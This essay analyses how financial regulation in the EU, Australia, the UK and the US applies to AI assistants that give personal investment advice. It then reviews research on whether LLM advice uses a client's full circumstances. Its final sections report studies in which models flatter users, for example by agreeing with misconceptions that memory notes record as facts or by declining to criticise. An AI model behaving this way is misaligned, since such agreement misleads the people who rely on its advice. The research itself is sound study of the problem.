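### The European Union and Australia

Under MiFID II, investment advice means a personal recommendation about a transaction in financial instruments. The recommendation must concern a particular instrument, be made to someone as an investor or potential investor, and either be presented as suitable for that person or be based on their circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public doesn't count. The stock allocation is based on Dana's circumstances but names no instrument, so it isn't investment advice under this definition. The trade meets every part of the test.

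MiFID II also exempts people who give investment advice in the course of another professional activity, if nobody pays them specifically for it. Legislators presumably had accountants and lawyers in mind, but an AI company could still rely on this exemption if its subscription costs the same whether or not the user asks about shares. A higher price for a plan with financial features would weaken the argument. ESMA and national regulators warned retail investors in March 2025 about using AI tools to invest, but that warning doesn't determine whether a tool's maker needs a licence.

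Australia's Corporations Act uses a different test. It covers recommendations or opinions intended to influence a decision about a particular financial product or a class of products. Advice is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect it to have done so. Shares are a class of product, so Australian law could treat a recommendation about how much of a portfolio to hold in shares as personal advice.

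| | Diversification explanation | Stock share | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably not advice about securities | Probably advice about securities; business and compensation open to dispute | Advice about securities; business and compensation open to dispute |
| United Kingdom | Guidance | Guidance, because it names no investment | Advice in content; business test and information-service exclusion open to dispute |
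| European Union | Not investment advice | Not investment advice, because it names no instrument | Personal recommendation; exemption for incidental advice open to dispute |
| Australia | At most general advice | Probably personal advice | Personal advice |

British and EU law therefore do not cover the answer that could matter most to Dana, which is how much of her $200,000 to keep in shares. That will probably affect her more than her choice between two similar funds. An assistant could recommend 90% instead of 50% without becoming any more likely to fall under either set of rules.

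### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The FCA's published view is that users of general-purpose models are not receiving regulated financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, argues that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". Fatchett describes testing the FCA's position by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, but acknowledges "genuine legal complications". Article 53 gives the challenge some support, because whether it applies depends on what someone advises, and it has no exemption for general-purpose products. The obvious complications are the business test and the exclusion for information services.

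The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance. The resulting Mills Review, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026, had already recommended that the FCA consider reviewing the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The proposed review would look at how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might result. Lawyers would examine where the boundary between advice and guidance falls in a conversation, how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool, and how the rules on promotions and on arranging deals apply when a chat moves between subjects. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend a change in the perimeter to the government, or keep its current approach.

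Mills was concerned that companies might add referral fees or paid placement to their assistants, and that services resembling regulated advice could become established outside the regulatory perimeter before oversight caught up. Already, an authorised firm needs specific permission even to offer targeted support, while in the FCA's view an unlicensed company can use Dana's exact balances to answer her questions.

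Yet Mills also found the overall framework sound and thought guidance could make it clear enough without new legislation. Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice. If a licensing rule led AI companies to refuse all questions about investments, many of the others would lose a cheap source of help. How much that loss matters depends on how good the help is, which is a reason to collect evidence on its quality before adopting such a rule.

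Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response on 19 October in a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven Mills recommendations into existing work. It also reports the FCA's view that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026) quotes Rusu as saying that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.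 Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The FCA is therefore unlikely, for now, to recommend that the government change the perimeter.

A distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built tools is simple to apply and has some basis in the business test, but it fits awkwardly with a law that regulates activities. A company could add account links, financial memories and a finance page to a general chatbot until it did everything a specialist tool did, and still call it general-purpose.

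The FCA went some way towards recognising this on 24 November, when it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page for companies that build AI agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's statement that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it. The FCA listed financial advice among the activities that might need authorisation, alongside payment services, promotions and credit broking. It also acknowledged that the legal questions can be complex where language models rely on personalised context, which would include memories and account data. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a product that begins by presenting information may come to need authorisation as its maker adds functions.

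Stan (2026) writes in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company enters regulated territory when its agent stops giving information and starts acting. That fairly describes the FCA's main worry, but under Article 53 a person can give regulated advice without taking any action, so an assistant that only talks may still need a licence. The FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It has also promised a "policy sprint" with companies and policymakers, but hasn't given a date.

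### What a disclaimer achieves

The usual disclaimer is that an assistant is "not a replacement for professional financial advice". This can correct a false belief that the assistant is a licensed adviser, but it has little effect on whether the assistant's maker needs a licence. Under the EU test, a recommendation is personal if it appears suitable for the client or is based on the client's circumstances. A prominent disclaimer might prevent an answer from appearing suitable, but the software still used Dana's balances to produce it. In the United States, a disclaimer is some evidence that a company doesn't present itself as an adviser. If the company meets the definition of an adviser anyway, the Advisers Act prevents it from contracting out of its duties.

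In 2021, in a case brought by the financial regulator ASIC, Australia's highest court held that staff at the bank Westpac had given customers personal advice, even though they had told them that the discussion was general and did not take account of personal needs. The staff had telephoned customers to encourage them to move retirement savings into Westpac accounts. They asked about customers' aims, such as saving on fees, and used the answers to recommend the move. The case concerned a licensed bank selling its own products, so the comparison is imperfect. But an assistant that disclaims personal advice and then builds a plan around a user's accounts contradicts itself in the same way.

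Disclaimers count for more in a negligence claim, because the user has to show that it was reasonable to rely on the advice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the case that established liability for careless advice in English law, the claimant lost because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". The House of Lords limited this defence in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), holding that a surveyor could not rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, who could be expected to depend on the survey. Disclaimers aimed at consumers must now also pass a statutory test of fairness. In the United States, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a 2025 defamation case over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist who saw the statement about possible errors. The journalist had doubted the statement, whereas Dana might have no reason to doubt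 an answer that quoted her balances correctly.

### What Dana could recover

Suppose an assistant advises Dana to sell shares only as her bills arrive, and a 30% fall in prices then leaves her $7,500 worse off than if she had sold early. If a broker had given her that advice, she could bring a claim in FINRA's arbitration system. A client of an authorised British adviser could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. She could use neither route against an AI company outside the regulatory perimeter.

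Proving that the company needed a licence might not help Dana much. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients who sue under the Advisers Act can cancel the contract and recover what they paid for advice, but can't claim damages. Dana might get back her subscription but none of the $7,500. British law lets a customer of an unlicensed firm recover money paid under the contract and any loss from having parted with it. That also seems to cover the subscription but not the fall in her shares. She would probably need another kind of claim to recover the investment loss.

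Negligence is the most natural claim. American courts generally do not award negligence damages for purely financial loss, but many states make an exception when a business carelessly supplies false information to guide someone's transactions. Courts have been reluctant to apply that exception to information published to everyone. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a New York court dismissed the claim of a subscriber who lost money relying on a misleading report from an electronic news service, because he had no special relationship with the publisher. Dana's case is much easier to distinguish from *Daniel* if the assistant wrote its answer for her from her own accounts. The personal data that bring an assistant closer to being regulated would therefore also help her claim.

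A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages after its chatbot misdescribed the rules on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the customer should have checked another page of its website. Unlike that chatbot's answer, advice to delay selling may contain no false statement, and a fall in the market doesn't prove that the advice was careless. Dana would have to show that a competent adviser would not have given that advice, and the company would reply that it never undertook to meet an adviser's standard. A lawsuit over $7,500 would probably cost more than it recovered.

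Product liability offers even less protection. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. In the United States, the limit on financial losses that restricts negligence claims usually applies to claims over defective products too.

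Consumer protection law gives regulators a more practical way to act, especially when a company has exaggerated what its product can do. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission required it to pay $193,000 in a settlement that became final in 2025. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies directly, up to 10% of worldwide turnover, for unfair commercial practices.

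American consumer finance law may also cover some of the questions that securities law leaves out. The Consumer Financial Protection Act prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive conduct by companies that give consumers financial advice on individual matters, including debt management. Its exemption for publications covers only information and recommendations that are not tailored to a particular consumer's needs. The Act could therefore apply to advice, based on Dana's linked accounts, to pay off her credit card before her car loan. Federal and state authorities can enforce the Act, but Dana can't sue under it herself. Many state consumer laws allow individual claims, usually for deception. Bad advice alone may not support such a claim, but a company would be at greater risk of liability if it advertised a full view of her finances while its software had no access to her brokerage holdings.

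## Whether AI advice reflects the client's full circumstances

An assistant can have every fact about a client on FINRA's list and still give advice that depends on only one of them. A human adviser who did that would fail the suitability requirement. Researchers have started to test AI models for this problem by changing facts about a client and recording how the advice changes. The clients in these tests are mostly invented or anonymous, and the model usually receives the facts in a single prompt, so the results apply only indirectly to an assistant that collects facts over years from chats and linked accounts.

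### Where the advice is sound

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and then request advice on spending and investing. Only 34% gave a dollar amount in their description. The researchers then simulated 1,000 financial lives from age 22. For each year of each life, they took what a respondent of similar age, income and employment status had written, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent the result to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model converted the written answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew pay, job losses and market returns at random, which set the person's finances for the following year.

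On the basics, the advice was better than what people do for themselves. Virtually all the simulated people who followed it had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, while more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than that. Nearly all the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, compared with two-thirds of respondents. The recommended allocation to stocks averaged about 65% and fell after age 45, broadly in line with economic theory. GPT-5.2's answers also covered subjects that people had left out. About 84% of the answers discussed keeping money within easy reach, which 6% of respondents mentioned.

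In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles, and they too judged the advice generally suitable. The portfolios' past returns matched those of professionally managed benchmarks, and larger models responded more to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones. But the profiles differed in risk preference, home country, gender, investment experience and interest in sustainability, none of which determines how much the investor can afford to lose. The study therefore supports the models' handling of willingness to take risk but hardly tests their handling of capacity for loss. Good past returns aren't evidence of that either, because a portfolio can perform well and still be unsuitable for someone who will need the money soon.

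The job losses simulated by Choukhmane and colleagues are closer to Dana's case. Losing a job cut a person's income by roughly half, and people who followed the advice cut their spending by a similar proportion, even when they had enough savings to cover the gap. In the researchers' benchmark economic model, people draw on their savings and their spending barely falls. GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of assets, a popular rule among financial advisers. Under that rule, Dana could withdraw $9,600 in a year when she needs $40,000.

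Adding each person's age, income, employment status and holdings to the prompt hardly changed the recommended drop in spending after a job loss, which suggests that missing figures were not the main cause. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner when the researchers used a prompt they wrote themselves. That prompt supplied the same figures, stated assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in planning over a lifetime. Linking an account gives an assistant the figures but not the assumptions or instructions, so linking alone may not correct the error.

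Neither prompt led GPT-5.2 to rebalance, which means selling some holdings and buying others to restore the intended mix. Its recommended portfolios drifted with the market because it tended to tell people where to put new savings and to leave existing holdings alone. Dana has no new savings, and her main decisions all concern shares she already owns. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra showed the same weaknesses.

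### Which client facts move the advice

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tried to measure how much each fact about a client contributes to a recommendation. They generated 1,000 client profiles covering age, income, savings, debt, dependants, risk tolerance, investment experience, investment timeline, education and marital status. They spread each characteristic over its whole range and kept the main financial ones almost uncorrelated, so a 30-year-old was about as likely as a 70-year-old to have millions saved. This is unrealistic, but it makes the effect of each characteristic easier to isolate. Four OpenAI models then built a portfolio for each client from 20 products, such as savings accounts, Treasury bonds, index funds and cryptocurrency.

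A model's written reasons may not show what determined the percentages it recommends for each type of asset. Ross and Lo therefore fitted a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, which predicts those percentages from the client's characteristics. If the surrogate predicts well, its structure is a fair guide to what drives the advice. For example, the surrogate explained 88% of the variation between clients in the share that GPT-4o put in equities.

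The surrogate gives each characteristic a share of the total importance, and the shares add up to 1. Ross and Lo summarise them in a feature-concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Suppose that risk tolerance has a share of 0.8 and that age and income have 0.1 each. The index is the sum of the squared shares, 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. It would be 0.33 if the three shares were equal and 1 if the advice depended on only one characteristic. Squaring gives larger shares more weight, so a high value means that one or two facts dominate.

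The index was 0.78 for GPT-4o's equity allocations. Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many factors depends on only one or two. They report that the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight across most models, and that the models made little use of income. Their detailed figures for equities extend slightly lower, from 88% for GPT-4o to about 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

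The full GPT-5.4 spread the weight more widely. Risk tolerance still had the largest share for equities, at 55%, but its cash allocation depended most on the client's liquid assets, which is at least a sign that capacity affected its advice.

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in equity allocation | The same, with web search | Overlap between clients' portfolios | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
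| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The last two columns compare each client's portfolio with every other client's. A value of 1 would mean that all clients received the same portfolio, and 0 that no two shared a holding. Ross and Lo required web searches because the models almost never searched when searching was optional. Searching spread the portfolios over more types of asset and reduced the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's decisions about cash from 82% to 42%. The effect on equities was small and uneven. The paper describes a 16% rise in GPT-4o's concentration index for equities, but its figures imply a fall of about that size, because the index can't exceed 0.69 when the largest share is 81%.

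Searching also made the portfolios of the three GPT-5.4 models more alike, probably because they read similar pages about current products. The models' explanations, however, often improved. In 87% of comparisons, AI judges from two other companies found GPT-5.4 Nano's reasoning more relevant to the client after a search. A client who read only the explanation could easily conclude that the advice had become more personal.

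The index is a limited measure of suitability. A single fact should sometimes dominate. For example, whether a client wanted to save for a child's education largely determined the use of tax-advantaged accounts, reasonably so because the product list included a college savings plan. The shares are also averages over 1,000 people, so if a model correctly kept money in cash for the few clients with a large bill due soon, that rule's share would be tiny. The profiles contained no such bill, and the shortest timeline was one to five years. Ross and Lo show that the advice depended heavily on one answer, but not that a model would ignore Dana's $40,000 if she mentioned it.

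*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, tested leading models on the same portfolio problem for households in 21 countries, using each country's local language. The models' explanations referred to local conditions, but their advice was nearly the same everywhere. The models also failed to use the household's balance sheet even when the prompt included it.

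Human advisers don't use everything they are given either. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) surveyed 424 independent German advisers and 450 members of the public in 2015. Each person saw 14 facts about each of five invented investors and recommended how much the investor should put into risky assets. Among the advisers, 75% marked the investor's age as relevant, 71% income and 69% risk tolerance. They generally followed portfolio theory, recommending more risk for investors with higher incomes and less for older ones. But the advisers' recommendations also varied with their own income and attitude to risk.

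The same four researchers added a language model to the comparison in *From Humans to Algorithms* (2026). *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the model's advice about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as advice from professional and lay human advisers. That could mean the model better respected clients' stated wishes, but it also makes the quality of the advice depend more on how accurate one answer is.

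Some client characteristics that should not affect the advice have a small effect on it. When Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to otherwise identical questions, the recommended share of diversified stocks fell by about half a percentage point that year. Differences in what men and women actually wrote had nearly twice that effect. Both effects are small compared with that of the client's answer about risk. Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence of gender discrimination.

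### When the same client gives a different answer

People often change their answers about how much risk they would take. In the US Survey of Consumer Finances, the same households chose one of four statements in 2007 and again in 2009, ranging from "not willing to take any financial risks" to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. Bakshi and colleagues found 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, and 41% of those people chose a different statement the second time. The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some had good reason to change. But in a study in Basel and Berlin, people answered twice, six months apart with no crisis in between, and 36% moved by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

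Bakshi and colleagues used these real answers to test seven models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For 800 of the American households, they gave each model the household's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and answer to the risk question. The model had to reply with one number, the percentage of financial assets to hold in stocks. They ran the test twice for each household, once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, and kept everything else the same.

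Across all 800 households, including the majority that had given the same answer twice, the recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For households whose answer had changed, the share moved by 24 to 35 points. It moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers repeated an identical prompt, so the changed answer caused most of the difference. For Dana, who has $240,000, a move of 24 to 35 points would be $57,600 to $84,000.

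Telling the models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest made little difference. For the 100 households tested with this prompt, the average movement was 13 to 19 points, compared with 12 to 18 with the original prompt.

In a further test, the researchers described another 100 households eleven times each, once for every answer from 0 to 10. Two of the models recommended no stocks for every client who answered 0, whatever the client's age or wealth. But among clients who answered 10, the average recommendation was 85% stocks for those under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 or over. Current models therefore do limit the risk they recommend to older people, which qualifies Ross and Lo's results from earlier models.

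Long written answers probably vary more than these single numbers. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same question five times and converted each reply into figures, the recommended equity share had a typical standard deviation of 6.5 points.

### How far to trust a stated preference

Some movement is right, because a client who really has become more cautious should receive different advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues apply classical test theory, a method that psychologists use to separate what a test measures from random error. They treat a client's answer, x, as the sum of a true attitude, t, and an error, e, which might come from mood or from misreading the question:

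x = t + e

The calculation needs two numbers from the survey. The first is the reliability of the answer, ρ, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects true differences in attitude. Its estimated value is 0.47, the correlation between the same people's two answers. The second is R², the share of the variation in answers that other facts about the client can predict, which is 0.21.

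If the total variation in answers is 1, then 0.47 of it is attitude and the other 0.53 is error. The facts predict 0.21. Random error has no connection with the facts, so all of that 0.21 must be attitude. An adviser who already knows the facts has 0.79 left to explain, of which 0.26 is attitude and 0.53 is error. The fraction of this remainder that an adviser should believe is

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 ≈ 0.33

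The adviser should start from the attitude the client's facts suggest and move a third of the way towards the client's answer. If the facts pointed to level 2 on the four-level question and the client chose level 4, the best estimate would be about 2.7. An unexpected answer should count for less when the facts predict the answer well. If the facts predict nothing, R² is zero and λ equals the reliability.

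By this standard the models reacted too strongly. The researchers told each model that answers to the risk question were very reliable, to estimate how it would respond if it knew the client's attitude for certain. Five of the seven models gave the answer almost exactly the same weight as they had without that instruction, and the two Claude models gave it somewhat more. The researchers scaled the response under this instruction down by λ to get a benchmark. Without the instruction, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the benchmark.

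That comparison needs several assumptions. The error must be unrelated to the client's true attitude and to the client's other facts. The model's advice must rise roughly in a straight line as the answer rises. The instructed response must match the model's response to a known attitude, which nobody can check directly. The retest correlation must also measure reliability, which is doubtful for 2007 to 2009 because it counts any genuine change of mind during the crisis as error. With the six-month figure of 0.57 instead, the models still moved 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as the benchmark. At 0.8, a higher reliability than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six models still exceeded the benchmark by 30–50%, while the excess for Claude Sonnet 5.5 could have been chance. The benchmark also accepts however much each model adjusts a portfolio for a known attitude, so a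 model could match it and still give poor advice. The measured movements of 10 to 16 points don't depend on the benchmark or its assumptions.

### Warning the model or asking the client

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt saying that the answer is unreliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement two years later. For six of the seven models, this cut the average movement by 4 to 9 points. But the models gave more weight to age and moved everyone towards a middling portfolio, whereas the formula requires moving each client towards what their own facts suggest. The average recommendation for clients who had said they would take no financial risk rose from 4% stocks to 22%.

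If the client refused by mistake, 22% might be an improvement. If the client meant it, the warning has overridden a preference that suitability rules require an adviser to respect. One answer isn't enough to determine which kind of client the model is advising, so the remedy helps some people and leaves others worse off.

Bakshi and colleagues also gave the models more information of the same sort by adding the client's answers to three questions about how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The advice moved less, but it also differed less between clients, and it became more cautious, with the average recommendation falling by 6 to 12 points. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, an account of research comparing AI models with human advisers, warns against mistaking caution for suitability.

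A clarifying question worked much better. The researchers tested this on 200 of the households, showing the model both the client's earlier answer and a new one that differed by one level. The adviser then asked whether the difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version, the client replied that they had misunderstood the statements and the old answer still held. In another, the client said they had reconsidered and meant the new answer. The table shows how far the recommended share of stocks moved, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models.

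| | New answer was a mistake | New answer was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Advice given with the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Advice given after one question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

Ideally, unwanted movement (the first column) would be close to zero and the response to real changes (the second) would stay high. The warning roughly halved both because it gave the model no way to distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. The question removed nearly all of the unwanted movement and preserved the response to real changes. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

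This is the most favourable case for asking, because the researchers wrote both the model's question and a clear reply from the client. A real client might say "I'm not sure, what do you think?", and an assistant might never ask. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025), a study in which people talked to AI advisers, found that the benefit of the advice depended on how accurately the adviser established the person's preferences. Advisers that got them wrong had little effect or even steered the person towards unsuitable assets.

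### What this implies for an old memory

None of these experiments gave a model a memory from years before, so applying them to Dana is an inference. Her assistant still has the two-year-old note that she likes high risk. Suppose she would have rated her risk tolerance 8 out of 10 then and would rate it 4 today. For clients aged 60 or over, the models that Bakshi and colleagues tested raised the share of stocks by about 5.2 percentage points for each point on that scale. An assistant that used the old rating instead of a new one would therefore recommend about 21 percentage points more in stocks, or $50,000 of her $240,000.

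The models adjust their advice for age, which might protect Dana to some extent. Even for clients her age with the highest possible appetite for risk, they recommended an average of 55% stocks, which for Dana would be $132,000 rather than the $225,000 she holds. But she would benefit only if the assistant reviewed her whole portfolio. She is asking how to raise $40,000, and if GPT-5.2's tendency to leave existing holdings alone is typical, the answer may never mention that she has too much in stocks.

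One objection to the reliability discount is much weaker when the answer is old. People may have changed their answers between 2007 and 2009 by mistake or because they had really changed their minds, and only mistakes would make a fresh answer unreliable. But an adviser needs Dana's attitude today, so both are reasons to doubt a two-year-old note. The correlation of 0.47 describes how well an answer predicts the same person's answer two years later, whatever the reason for any change. On that reasoning, a third is about the right weight for an average client's two-year-old answer, given up-to-date facts about everything else. It is probably too much for Dana, who has lost her job since then.

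Giving less weight to the client's stated preference doesn't correct an out-of-date fact about her circumstances. If the assistant's notes still list her as employed when she no longer has a job, the starting estimate is wrong, and so is any judgment of the loss she could absorb. Discounting her preference would then give more weight to a salary she no longer earns. A stored time horizon goes out of date in the same way. A recommendation that suited the client on the recorded facts could be unsuitable on the day she receives it, even if the reasoning is correct.

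A dated memory could also help to prevent this. The clarifying question worked because the model had both the earlier answer and the new one. Dana may not have given a new answer. In that case, the evidence that the note is out of date is in her bank account, which no longer receives her salary. An assistant would have to treat that as a reason to ask again, much as the SEC expects of an adviser who learns that a client has retired. It could do so only if the note recorded its date and her circumstances at the time.

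What the assistant asks matters too. In the scripted test, the models followed the client's preference slightly more closely once the client had confirmed it. If the assistant asks Dana only whether she still likes risk, and she sincerely says yes, it may become more likely to leave the $25,000 in shares even though she needs that money. It would also have to ask when she needs the money and what she would live on if her shares fell before then.

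## How remembered beliefs make an assistant more likely to agree

Suitability rules expect an adviser to use what it knows about a client, so an assistant that ignored everything Dana had told it would advise her badly. Yet some of what she told it should have no effect on what it recommends. Suppose her assistant holds three notes about her:

- she needs $40,000 within a year, which is a fact about her finances;
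- she likes taking risks, which is a preference;
- her former employer's shares are safe, which is a belief about the world.

The fact and the preference both help determine what suits her, but the belief shows an adviser only that she needs an explanation of concentration risk.

Remarks don't always fit one category. "I can afford to lose some money" sounds like a fact, but it is Dana's own estimate of her capacity for risk, and under European guidelines, firms should not rely unduly on such estimates. Her comment that the shares "feel like the safe part" might express attachment to a company she worked for as well as a mistaken claim about it. An adviser can respect the attachment up to a point. Preferences also have limits. However much Dana likes risk, shares are not a sensible place for the $40,000 she needs within a year.

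Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. It is memory-induced when it comes from stored information about the user rather than anything said in the current conversation. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, point out that memory makes sycophancy harder to notice and longer-lasting. Dana can ask a neutral question about raising $40,000 and get an answer shaped by an opinion she voiced two years ago. If she has forgotten that opinion, she has little reason to suspect that the assistant is agreeing with her. The same note can affect every later answer until someone removes it.

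### How an opinion turns into evidence

Stored notes sit in the same prompt as the account data, so unless a note's wording shows that it records an opinion, the model has little to distinguish it from a bank balance. The software that writes the notes often removes that wording. *Belief Memory*, a 2026 paper on memory design, describes how most memory systems reduce ambiguous evidence to a single conclusion and discard the alternatives. When Dana called her employer's shares safe, she might have meant that she knew the business well, that the price had been steady so far, or nothing much. The note "Holds employer shares as safe investment" keeps only one reading.

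*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim over five messages. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new session, so the claim could carry over only through notes the agent had chosen to write. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a settled fact. In 25.0%, the note left out that the claim came from the user.

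The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of the runs in which the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% of the others. Most of this gap probably comes from the saved note rather than from agents saving claims they would have accepted anyway, because the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task and 25 points within the same pairing of model and program. The user's phrasing also affected whether a claim was saved. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims that the user presented as a personal opinion, and 74% when the user presented the same claims as their own notes. An assistant would therefore be less likely to save Dana's passing remark than the same remark with a request to remember it.

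A separate experiment, in *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the extraction step itself adds sycophancy. The researchers, who work at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, built a benchmark called MIST from 598 existing questions about science, medicine and morals. For each question, they had AI models write a conversation in which a user voices a plausible misconception and a chatbot responds. The model under test then answered the question in a new chat, where it saw either the whole earlier conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it.

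The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with no context, and measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

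On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of agreement rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The whole conversation also contains the misconception, so hearing the user's view can't explain the difference. Mem0 added only about 47 tokens (a few dozen words) to each moral question, and these typically kept what the user had said but not the chatbot's reply. With Mem0, the rate was nearly the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps more of the chatbot's side, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the chatbot had been critical.

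Bensal and colleagues also tested the notes separately from the prompt that introduces them. On the moral questions with a minimal prompt, the models switched to the user's answer in 27.7% of cases when they saw extracted notes and 12.6% when they saw the raw conversation. The memory system's usual prompt raised the rate for the raw conversation to 21.4%. Both the content of the notes and the instruction to use them therefore contribute to the switching.

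Dana's case could be closer to either column of the table. Whether one company's shares are riskier than a broad fund is a textbook question, and the notes did little damage on those. But deciding whether she should sell her single-company shares first takes judgment, as the moral questions do, and an assistant could agree with her about that without saying anything false.

### How much a memory raises agreement

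*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 American college students asked the researchers' chatbot about 90 ordinary questions each. The researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A judging model counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

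| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

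The changes are regression estimates in percentage points, so Gemini would go from excusing the person in 30% of answers to roughly 75%. For three of the models, a short profile again had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the information in it. The students had mostly asked about coursework, writing and daily life, so their profiles are unlikely to have contained any opinion on the ten conflicts. Merely having information about the person seems to have made these models less likely to criticise. GPT 5.1 did not behave this way, although it started from a higher rate than Gemini or Claude.

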